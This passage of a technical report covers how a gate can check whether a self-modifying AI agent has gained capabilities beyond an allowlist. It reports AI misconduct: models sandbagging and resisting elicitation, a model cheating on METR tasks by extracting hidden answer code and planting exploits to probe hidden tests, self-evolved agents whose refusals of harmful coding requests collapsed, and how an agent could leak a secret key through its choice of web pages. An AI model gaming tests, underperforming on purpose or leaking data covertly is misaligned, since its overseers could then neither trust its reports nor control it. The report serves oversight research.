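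It is also possible to forecast the end of a long run from its beginning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits this curve to the early part of such a run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the highest rate the run would reach, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 1,000 hours on one processor, the model reaches 40% after 1,000 hours and 50% after 3,000.

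*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts from such curves in mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the compute already used, but that forecasts in coding and planning varied more. The curves usually start after about 1,500 processor-hours, by which time a partly trained candidate exists. They describe success only on tasks like the ones in training.

### Forecasts of side effects

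An update may change behaviour that has nothing to do with its purpose. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) lists cases in which models behaved badly in general after being fine-tuned on insecure code, or trained to flatter users or cheat for rewards. The effects of training on good traits can also spread. These are mostly changes in what a model is willing to do, which a forecast of test scores would miss.

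Some researchers try to predict such effects from the training data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tests this on data that looks harmless but makes a model favour something, such as pandas or New York City. It compares its method with simpler ones, including keyword search and a language model that reads the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) also gives a language model only the data set and asks it to list specific changes in behaviour that training on it would cause, each based on a feature of the data.

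A developer could easily add this step to a gate, and it might have caught the private details in Irregular's training material. I wouldn't rely on it for much else. Insecure code looks like a coding problem, so a reader who had never heard of the experiments would probably predict only that the model will write worse code.

### Building the candidate and testing it

Instead of forecasting, the developer can make the change to a copy of the agent that has no access to real users or systems, and measure what the copy does. OpenAI went further before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, because anyone who downloaded the model could try the same. The fine-tuned versions were less capable than OpenAI's o3,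 which was below the company's threshold for high risk, and this contributed to the decision to release. A gate that approves self-modifications needs this kind of test if the modified agent will be able to retrain itself, because the agent could then produce such fine-tuned versions after approval.

Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show what it can do. They can improve the prompt, add tools, allow more attempts or fine-tune the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends as much effort as a motivated attacker would make. It cites a case in which tools and step-by-step reasoning improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. It also acknowledges that there is always another way to improve a score, so testers have no clear stopping point.

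A weak attempt can only make a model look less able than it is, since an untried prompt might still work. Even careful benchmarks often allow only one attempt per question. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), a study of 21 models and 16 benchmarks, concludes that such scores can significantly understate what people could achieve with several attempts and a choice of models.

To measure how much a test misses, you need a model whose hidden abilities are known. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning each model without the password, and compared the result with its score when the password was present.

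Fine-tuning worked well when the researchers had good examples to train on:

- On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability.
- Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each short answer carries little information.
- Training on one subject usually recovered the ability in others, even when different passwords protected them.

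Training was less successful without good examples. When the researchers trained a locked model on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, it did better than Llama 7B but often remained well below its hidden level. The ability to explain mistakes in code never fully recovered with training on reference explanations, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. When the researchers had no examples, they rewarded correct answers instead. This often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes got an answer right. On mathematics, the locked model was imitating a model that almost never got one right, so there were very few correct answers to reward.

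This is a problem for gates because testers are most likely to lack good examples of abilities that exceed their own. The experiments may also make recovery look too easy. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they added the locks through fine-tuning, which may hide the ability only superficially. In a small experiment with models that had learned the lock from the start, recovery took two to four times as much data.

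*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a model may also underperform on purpose so that evaluators underestimate the harm it could cause. More recent experiments are less encouraging than those of 2024. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports locked models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning while performing well on unrelated tasks. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), methods that look for deception in a model's internal activity vary between models and generalise poorly. A low score after strong elicitation is still much better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a low score from one prompt.

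### When only the harness changes

A model's score can change greatly while its weights stay the same. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, showed this in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the model has to learn by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both published on the same day.

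The harnesses differ in what information they keep available to the model. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses a long conversation instead of cutting it off. The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap between the harnesses is large at every setting.

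| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Two months before, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games without the same two features and 38.3% with them. The old harness deleted the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show an even larger difference in percentage points.

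A change of harness is easy to mistake for a change of model. Several outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had made the same mistake.

Suppose the coding agent proposes to edit only its context management, the code that decides which earlier messages the model sees. The new version will summarise old messages instead of deleting them. The edit doesn't change the weights or add a tool or credential, so static analysis and the closure find nothing new. But if the effect were similar to Astra's, the agent might go from failing most long tasks to completing nearly all of them. If the threshold for a competence were 80%, Astra would have it with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness.

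A gate should treat an edit to context management like a new model and repeat the competence tests with the candidate's own harness, because testing the model in the evaluator's usual harness would miss the change.

The developer should test the present agent with the harness that agent actually uses. If it were tested with the best harness available, it would already seem to have the ability, so D would no longer include that ability. A result from the better harness is still a useful warning, and the developer should compare it with the allowlist as soon as it appears, instead of assuming that the present agent is acceptable.

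### More reliable or able to do more

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested whether a better harness lets an agent solve new tasks or only makes it more reliable. They kept the model the same and ran agents up to 128 times on each task, before and after an automatic process had improved the harness.

On LawBench, where the agent predicts criminal charges from a case description, the new harness raised the success rate on a single attempt by about 25 percentage points. Given 64 attempts per task, the agent solved 53 of 100 tasks at least once with the old harness and 56 with the new one, so most of the gain came from solving tasks more reliably. With the new harness, the agent solved 7 tasks that it had never solved with the old one, and failed 4 that it had. D would contain those 7 tasks, although luck might account for a few of them.

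When an agent can look things up, a small edit to its harness can give it a new ability. In one question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several articles, the agent had to identify the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness repeated the original question as its second search and never found the relevant article in 128 attempts. The new one searched for the name the agent had just learned, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. The model and the search tool were the same, so neither a list of tools nor a test of the model alone would have predicted the change.

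Changes to memory can have similar effects. *MemoHarness* (2026) describes an agent whose harness learns from past tasks. Without a change of model, this raised its success rate on a benchmark of financial work from 60% to 76.7%. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which presents a system for rewriting harnesses automatically, notes that a small change to memory, retrieval or prompts can affect behaviour many steps later. A reviewer can see the immediate effect of such an edit but has little chance of predicting its effect on a task with hundreds of steps.

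### Choosing between the two

Forecasting usually takes less computing time than building the changed model, but not always. Luo and colleagues' short trial takes about eight minutes, but the predictor first needs a collection of completed runs. In their example, ten full runs take about 30 processor-hours. At that rate, the 1,300 runs behind their main results would take 3,900 processor-hours, while building one candidate would take three. A developer who expects only a few updates would do better to build each one.

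Testing can cost far more than building. ARC Prize's runs of Astra on one benchmark cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that the expense of full agent evaluations limits how many new harnesses a developer can try. An agent that saves a note to memory after every task can't go through a full evaluation each time.

| | Forecast | Build and test |
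|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for each change, once results from many earlier models or runs exist | Low to build for a new prompt, higher for new weights, and often very high for the tests |
| Error | Too high or too low, and worst for unusual changes | Usually too low, because of weak elicitation |
| Abilities covered | Those that somebody has measured on earlier models or runs | Those that somebody tests for |
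| Main risk | Accepting a candidate on a mistaken forecast | The candidate exists and may escape its isolation or be stolen |

The risk in the last row depends on the change. For a new prompt, the candidate is a copy of the agent with different text, which anyone who can run the agent could make. Training new weights, however, may create an ability that didn't exist anywhere before. The developer must then protect the weights from theft and make sure the agent can't affect anything outside the test. Rejecting the candidate doesn't remove the risk until every copy has been deleted. If the proposing agent has the training tools, as Irregular's did, it may have built the candidate before a proposal reaches the gate.

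Forecasts are therefore most useful for deciding whether to build a candidate, and under what precautions. Suppose the coding agent proposes to train on a collection of security reports. The developer might fine-tune a copy on a few hundred of them and see it begin to find flaws that the agent had always missed. The developer could then refuse the full run, or carry it out on machines without a network connection and pause to test the model. If the copy shows no new abilities, the developer still has to test the finished candidate, because training on the full collection may produce abilities that a few hundred reports did not.

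## Measuring the difference between the old agent and the new one

After testing the present agent and the candidate, the developer has to calculate D, the set of capabilities that only the candidate has. For permissions, this is set subtraction, so anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. If the coding agent's credential lets it read and write in a repository, and the candidate's also lets it delete, D contains "delete".

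The two lists must use the same units. Suppose the present agent may read repositories 1, 2 and 3, and the candidate may read "all repositories". Comparing the text would show one new permission. If the developer first expands "all" into the five repositories on the server, D contains repositories 4 and 5, which is much more useful to a reviewer.

Comparing the old and new agents' competence requires statistics, because a limited number of trials can only estimate each agent's true success rate.

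### Small changes across a threshold

With a threshold of 50%, an update that raises an agent's true success rate from 48% to 52% adds a new capability to D, while one that raises it from 52% to 95% adds nothing. Separate entries for several thresholds, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, would detect the larger improvement.

An agent can also pass a capability threshold by chance. If the threshold is 50 of 100 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 48% will pass about 38% of the time. If the developer tests this same agent twice and labels the results "old" and "new", there is about a 24% chance that the new version will seem to have gained the capability.

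Running the same version twice is a good way to measure how much results vary by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with versions of two small open models. He measured what this report calls willingness, such as whether a model would take resources that its task didn't need. On those questions, two samples from the same version typically differed by about three points. His test wrongly reported a difference for 2 of 40 versions, as expected from a test with a 5% false alarm rate.

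### How many trials are enough

If an agent fails in all 100 attempts to break into a test server, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 3%. At that rate, the agent would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 100 more independent attempts, so the test doesn't rule out a likely break-in if the agent gets that many attempts in use. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the developer would need about 5,840 test attempts with no successes.

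Comparing two versions also takes many trials. If their true rates are p and q, the number of trials for each version is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices: a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, counting apparent changes in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 432 trials per version, and a slightly more exact one gives 435. Telling 5% from 7.5% takes about 1,470 per version.

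*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, which gives a more precise comparison from the same number of trials. Suppose the present agent solves 45 of 100 tasks and the candidate solves 55. If the two versions attempted different tasks and were equally good, a gap of at least ten points would appear about 18% of the time. Now suppose they attempted the same tasks, and the candidate solved 15 that the present agent failed but failed 5 that the present agent solved. If the versions were equally good, each of those 20 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time.

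Running each task several times also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does, and that averaging over repeated attempts can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller. Rewording a question is less useful than adding a new one, because answers to the same question tend to agree. Kaplan therefore asked 30 questions in six wordings each but based his error estimates on 30 independent questions rather than 180.

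### Testing many capabilities at once

If a developer tests 200 capabilities at the 5% level and the update has changed none of them, ten tests on average will falsely show a change. About five of these will look like gains and go into D. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

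The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 200 tests then uses a significance level of 0.025%, and the chance of even one false alarm is at most 5%. However, with 435 trials per version, the chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% falls from 80% to about 19%. Getting back to 80% takes about 1,124 trials per version, or roughly 450,000 trials across all the capabilities instead of 174,000.

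A milder correction limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. With a limit of 10%, a developer who gets 30 alarms can expect at most about three of them to be false. The correction usually misses fewer real changes than Bonferroni, but more than no correction would.

Missing a dangerous capability is usually worse for a gate than investigating a false alarm. The developer could therefore run all 200 tests at the 5% level, then use new trials to retest only the capabilities that seem to have changed. An average of 0.5 of the ten false alarms would appear again in the retest. If the retest uses 900 trials per version, the two stages together detect a rise from 5% to 10% about 78% of the time, nearly as often as the first stage alone.

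With an ordinary test, a developer can also easily find no difference by collecting too little data. With 20 trials per version, a rise from 5% to 10% means two expected successes instead of one, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. A gate should instead require evidence that a capability hasn't grown by more than a stated margin. Kaplan reports such evidence as an "equivalence bound", the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the change. If that interval runs from −1 to +4 percentage points, the bound is ±4. A developer who will tolerate a rise of at most three points must collect more data or reject the candidate.

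### Scoring and settings

More trials don't help if it is unclear what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. But the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

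| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

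How the developer scores cheating can decide whether a capability enters D. Suppose the present agent solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating. The candidate solves 48, cheats on 20 and fails the other 32. Its success rate is 48% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the developer discards those attempts, and 68% if cheating counts as success. If an agent must reach 55% to count as having the capability, the candidate gains it under the last two rules but not under the first.

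Cheating on a test can also reveal a capability. An agent that can extract hidden code from its test environment may be able to do the same elsewhere, and this ability probably isn't on the allowlist. The developer should record it as a separate capability and score the old and new agents by the same rules.

Settings can matter just as much. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying how many were subtly harmful. He then asked it questions about whether it would seek resources or access beyond what its task needed. The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers fell compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

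| Harmful share of the training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

A gate that tested the 75% version only with reasoning on would have detected no change. If the agent later edited its harness to switch reasoning off and save money, the change in its behaviour would appear. Both versions therefore need testing with each setting they could use. Kaplan's experiment used small models and deliberately harmful data, so the size of the effect may differ for an ordinary update.

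### Which version to compare with

If the present agent is already within the allowlist, testing only D, the capabilities that the candidate has and the present agent lacks, is as good as testing the whole candidate. For competence, nobody can be certain that the present agent is within the allowlist, because earlier tests may have missed something. The developer should therefore compare the whole candidate with the allowlist whenever the tests improve.

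Comparing each version with its predecessor also misses slow drift. Suppose the gate's test can only detect changes of at least five percentage points, and each update raises the agent's success rate at breaking into servers by two points. Every update passes, and after ten updates the rate has risen from 10% to 30%. A comparison with the original version would have found a six-point rise at the third update.

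Medical regulators face a similar problem, known as "bio-creep", when each new treatment only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version could be up to five points worse on one measure if it was better on the other.

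The simulations tracked the sensitivity and specificity of the last approved version of the software. In one, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so the software gradually got worse on both. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement.

| Policy | Gradual decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
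|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% and 78.8% | 69.7% and 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.9% and 71.5% | 80.1% and 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.8% and 77.9% | 74.9% and 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78.1% and 77.8% | 79.9% and 79.9% |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed the gradual decline. Comparing only with the original prevented most of it but did badly in the other simulation, because software that had improved could then get much worse and still match the original. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both.

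These simulations concern falling accuracy, whereas a gate looks for rising capability, but the choice of reference has similar effects. Suppose the original agent had capabilities {1, 2, 3}, the company later removed 3, and a candidate regains it. Compared with the original, the candidate has nothing new. To compare it with every approved version a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, the gate can calculate

D = K(a') \ (K(a₀) ∩ K(a₁) ∩ … ∩ K(aₙ))

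which contains everything the candidate can do that at least one approved version couldn't. Here D is {3}. The gate will keep rechecking capabilities that it approved in earlier updates, but looking them up on the allowlist is quick.

Mistakes also accumulate over many updates. If the gate has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting any one unacceptable candidate, it has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten. Feng and colleagues control this by giving the gate an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part is restored after a fixed period. Without this, the gate would eventually approve almost nothing. They conclude that an automatic policy can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating, and suggest a full expert review every couple of years. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*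 (2020) adds that this kind of error control holds only while the data distribution stays the same, which is unlikely for an agent whose users and tasks change.

### How self-modification affected refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve*, the 2025 study that described the reused privacy tool, measured drift in real agents, examining changes to their models, memory, tools and workflows. For models, memory and workflows, it compared safety before and after the change. For tools, it measured only how often agents created or reused them unsafely, and how often agents refused to make tools from outside projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code.

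An experiment on memory used SE-Agent, a coding agent that saves strategies from past tasks, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through the ordinary software repairs in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds. It then received requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, first without the saved strategies and then with them in its prompt. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights were the same throughout.

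The agent became much more willing to attempt these requests. We can't tell whether it also became more competent at them, because it had attempted almost none before. The researchers also let a program optimise the steps of another coding agent's workflow. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful responses rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. If every request the agent didn't refuse counts as an attempt, its success rate per attempt rose only from 85% to 88%, so nearly all of the increase came from the agent's greater willingness to attempt the requests. The new workflow, which generated three answers and chose one, looked harmless, but it tended to choose the most detailed answer, even when that made the code more harmful.

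The SE-Agent result comes from one model and one set of requests, and part of the effect may be due to the longer prompt rather than the strategies' content. However, telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%, which suggests that it had been relying too much on its memories.

Other tests in the study repeated the measurement during the process. When the researchers trained two small models on tasks that the models had generated themselves, and checked safety every ten steps for 200 steps, it declined gradually. A customer-service agent with a growing memory behaved differently. It remained stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly became unsafe by round 60, after it gave an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. (There were only ten test questions at each check, so these figures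 are imprecise.)

Evaluators need to compare the agent with a fixed version to detect gradual decline, and test it often to detect sudden changes. Testing only at the time of the update may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues for measurements over time because an agent may later reuse a harmless memory in a context where it is unsafe. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for such failures, gives the example of a medical assistant that remembers one user's remark that caffeine relieves headaches.

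### Comparing what happens inside the models

All these tests require someone to choose what to measure. Model diffing compares two models directly, usually through their internal activity, so it may reveal changes that nobody thought to test for.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, do this for models with different designs. Their method works roughly as follows:

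1. Both models read the same text while a program records the activity in their middle layers.
2. A second program, called a crosscoder, learns to reconstruct that activity from "features", which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. It reserves some features for each model and lets both models share the rest.
3. A language model describes each reserved feature by looking at the passages that activate it most.
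4. The researchers strengthen or weaken promising features and see whether the model's answers change. This is called steering.

In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not known about. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing but mostly made the text up. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. They also found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. This feature appeared every time they retrained the crosscoder, but some narrower political features did not.

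Most features that the method assigned to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic also cautions that one comparison can produce thousands of features. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to find possible differences and then verifying them with other tests. They add that when only one model has a feature, the other may still represent the same concept differently, so a feature missing from the old model is not enough to put a capability in D.

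The method suits an agent that switches to another model. If an agent retrains itself, the gate needs to compare the model with its own fine-tuned version, and the method had difficulty with this in preliminary tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can rotate the pattern that represents an old concept, and that methods of this kind can't yet tell the rotated pattern from a new one.

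Simpler comparisons may work better for fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject shifts its internal activity in ways that reveal the subject. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts a crosscoder to identify what a model was fine-tuned on. It does about as well as Minder and colleagues' method and doesn't need an AI agent to question the model.

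Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need only the models' logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of one). For each token v after a text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = new model's logit − old model's logit

One method compares the old and new models' token scores at many positions in ordinary web text, finds the tokens whose scores increase most at each position, and counts how often each token appears among them. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in an unrelated article. The method found words related to about a third of the biases that researchers had hidden in a model, without asking the model about them. It also outperformed Minder and colleagues' method when the training data included unrelated text, which makes the subject harder to detect.

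Suppose the coding agent has trained itself on a collection of documents that nobody has read closely. If words such as "exploit" and "overflow" rank near the top, the developer should test for security skills first, because the next thousand trials would be most useful there. The words don't show whether the agent can break into anything.

Internal measurements can also detect changes that don't show up in a model's answers. In Kaplan's experiment, measurements of seven traits inside the reasoning model shifted steadily as the harmful share of its training data grew, even though its answers with reasoning turned on hardly changed. This particular method still needed a list of traits chosen in advance.

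A language model can also look for differences in what the two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this works about as well as comparing internal features and usually describes differences more abstractly. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an AI auditor also writes its own prompts. It can request up to five answers per prompt from each model, over at most ten turns, and must test its ideas before reporting them. For example, the auditor discovered, without being asked to check for it, that Gemini 3 Flash could write text of an exact length, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed. New competence of this kind belongs in D.

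When the two models were identical, the auditor rarely reported a difference. But when researchers had trained one model to assume its user was female, the auditor missed that change and found others, such as the model no longer mentioning that it was an AI when giving advice in dangerous situations. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the test model's many side effects. An agent that retrains itself may well have side effects too, and the most obvious ones could distract an auditor from a more dangerous change.

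If an agent edits only its harness, comparing the internals of the old and new models on the same text will show no difference, because the model hasn't changed. An auditor could still detect the edit's effects by comparing outputs, provided it queries the two complete agents, each with its own instructions, memory and tools.

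## Testing new capabilities against the allowlist

After the developer calculates the capability difference D, the gate must check each capability in D against the allowlist. This is easy when D and the allowlist use the same wording. But if the list permits the agent to "read public documentation" and D contains "send a web request to any address", somebody has to decide whether the permission covers the capability. The answer depends on how precisely the allowlist entry is written and what counts as a match.

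### How to write an entry

An entry should name an action, the resources it applies to, the conditions that must hold, and a limit on how much or how long. For the coding agent's web tool, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Retrieve a page |
| Resource | The documentation sites of five named libraries |
| Conditions | The agent is working on a repair, and picks the page from a published index |
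| Limit | 20 requests per task, until the end of the year |

This settles several questions that "read public documentation" left open. It excludes forum posts, and the agent can't put source code in an address because it doesn't write the address.

Existing designs use similar fields. Zhang and Zhang write a permission as a "lease", which has a goal, a phase of the task, a set of resources, a set of effect types and a budget of actions. In *Agent libOS*, an entry specifies a resource, the rights over it and one of three answers: allow, ask or deny. It can also have constraints, an expiry date and a set number of uses. "Ask" is useful for actions that are fine only in some cases, because a person can decide each time.

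Fields like these suit affordances and authority. An entry for a competence instead needs a success rate, a number of attempts and a set of tools. It can't be conditional, because an agent that can find security flaws while repairing the company's code can also find them later in someone else's code. The company can only restrict what the agent can do with the flaws, so it has to put the conditions on the agent's authority.

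### Matching a capability to an entry

The strictest gate accepts a capability only if it exactly matches an entry on the allowlist. It rarely accepts anything by mistake, but it would reject "read repository 2" even if the list permits "read repositories 1 to 5".

A more useful gate tests for containment. Let an entry permit the actions A on the resources R in the situations C, up to n times a day. A new capability with the corresponding parts A′, R′, C′ and n′ fits the entry if

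A′ ⊆ A, R′ ⊆ R, C′ ⊆ C and n′ ≤ n

Zhang and Zhang compare leases in much the same way. Suppose an allowlist entry permits reading repositories 1 to 5 up to 100 times a day. A capability to read repository 2 up to 50 times a day falls within that entry. A capability to read repositories 2 and 6 doesn't, because the entry excludes repository 6, although the gate could split the capability and accept the part for repository 2.

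All parts of a new capability must match the same allowlist entry. Suppose one entry permits reading repositories 1, 2 and 3, and another permits writing to repository 4. Together they permit four combinations of action and repository. A gate that checked the action and the repository separately would permit all eight combinations, including writing to the three repositories that the agent may only read.

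The containment check must also compare the resources themselves, not their names. A rule that permits every path beginning with "/project" also permits the folder "/project-secrets", and a link inside a permitted folder may lead outside it. *Agent libOS* therefore converts file paths to a standard form before checking them.

Some allowlist entries, such as "public documentation" and "harmless formatting change", can't be turned into sets because their wording calls for judgement. A person or a language model can judge whether a capability fits, but the description they are judging was usually written by the agent that wants the change. In *Agent libOS*, an optional classifier can assess requests and block an automatic approval or call for a person's review, but it can't supply a missing permission. Flagging too many requests wastes some time, and the other rules still apply to any request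 the classifier wrongly lets through.

### Reading documentation or sending any request

Suppose the allowlist contains "read documentation from the web" and D contains "send any web request". The gate should reject the change, but it might accept it if it compares the descriptions for similarity, since both concern the web and the agent will probably say the tool is for documentation.

The gate should test for containment rather than similarity, because similarity is the same in both directions. Reading documentation is one kind of web request, but most web requests are not for documentation. If the list permitted any web request and D contained only "read documentation", the gate should accept. If the two were swapped, it should reject, but the similarity score would be the same.

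A tool can make many more actions possible than the allowlist permits. If the agent's machine can reach 1,000 sites, and the tool can either retrieve a page or submit data, there are 2,000 combinations of site and action. An allowlist entry for retrieving pages from five documentation sites covers five of those combinations.

The gate can also wrongly refuse a tool that stays within the allowlist. Suppose the agent proposes a narrower tool that can reach only the five sites. A static analyser such as Capslock will label it NETWORK, as it would any tool that opens a connection. If the gate treats that label as "send any web request", it will refuse the tool. The developer can avoid this by enforcing the list of sites with a proxy, a separate program that handles all the tool's traffic. The proxy's list then gives a much better projection than the label.

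Even a precise entry lets some information out, because each request reveals which page the agent chose. If the index has 1,000 pages, each choice can convey about 10 bits to anyone who can see the site's logs, so an agent could leak a 256-bit secret key in 26 requests. With a limit of 20 requests per task, it would need two tasks, so a company worried about this should also limit the total number of requests across tasks.

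### When most new capabilities are harmless

An allowlist holds back many harmless capabilities, but it also holds back harmful ones that nobody foresaw. Suppose 1,000 new capabilities turn up over a year, of which 10 are harmful, and the allowlist covers 700 of the 990 harmless ones. A person then has to review the other 300, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each, nearly all of it spent on capabilities that turn out to be fine. A denylist would need no reviews, but if the people who wrote it had foreseen only six of the ten harmful capabilities, the other four would get through.

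If the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful capabilities, the allowlist lets one through and is clearly better than the denylist. But a reviewer who approves almost everything may stop reading closely. If the reviewer catches only half, five get through, which is worse than the denylist. In this example, the allowlist is safer only if the reviewer catches more than 60%.

People who get constant requests may also broaden the list. A company tired of approving documentation sites one at a time could easily write "send any web request", which would protect very little. Zhang and Zhang mention a related problem, consent fatigue, in systems that ask for confirmation before every action.

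The argument for an allowlist is strongest where a mistake is hard to undo, such as sending data outside the company, because a wrong refusal only causes a delay. Entries for editing files inside a sandbox can be much broader, since the developer can restore the files.

Using both lists also helps. In the example, the denylist would automatically block six harmful capabilities, leaving 294 to review, four of them harmful. A reviewer who missed half of those four would let only two through.

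### How Chrome handles updates to extensions

Google's Chrome browser has faced a similar problem for years because its extensions (small programs that add features) update automatically. Each extension declares the permissions it requires. Chrome records the extension's granted permissions, which the user has approved at some point, and its active permissions, which it holds now.

Chrome checks extension updates for new capabilities by comparing the permissions each update requires with those already granted. If an update needs a new permission that carries a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees.

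Chrome keeps the number of requests down in two ways. Some permissions, such as the one for storing an extension's own settings, carry no warning, so an update can add them silently. A broad permission also covers narrower ones. If the user has let an extension read and change data on every website, an update can add, without a new warning, permission to see the addresses of open tabs.

This comparison misses new behavior that a broad permission already allows. An update to that extension could start recording what the user types on web pages without needing a new permission. The problem is likely to be worse for agents because they may find new uses for a permission by themselves, whereas somebody has to program an extension to misuse its access.

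Chrome also lets an extension drop a permission in one version and regain it in a later one without asking the user, because the permission is still in the granted set. This saves the user from approving the same permission twice, but it is a poor rule for an agent if somebody removed the capability on purpose. Comparing the candidate with every approved version, as in the medical software example, would put the capability back in D.

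### NanoClaw's approvals

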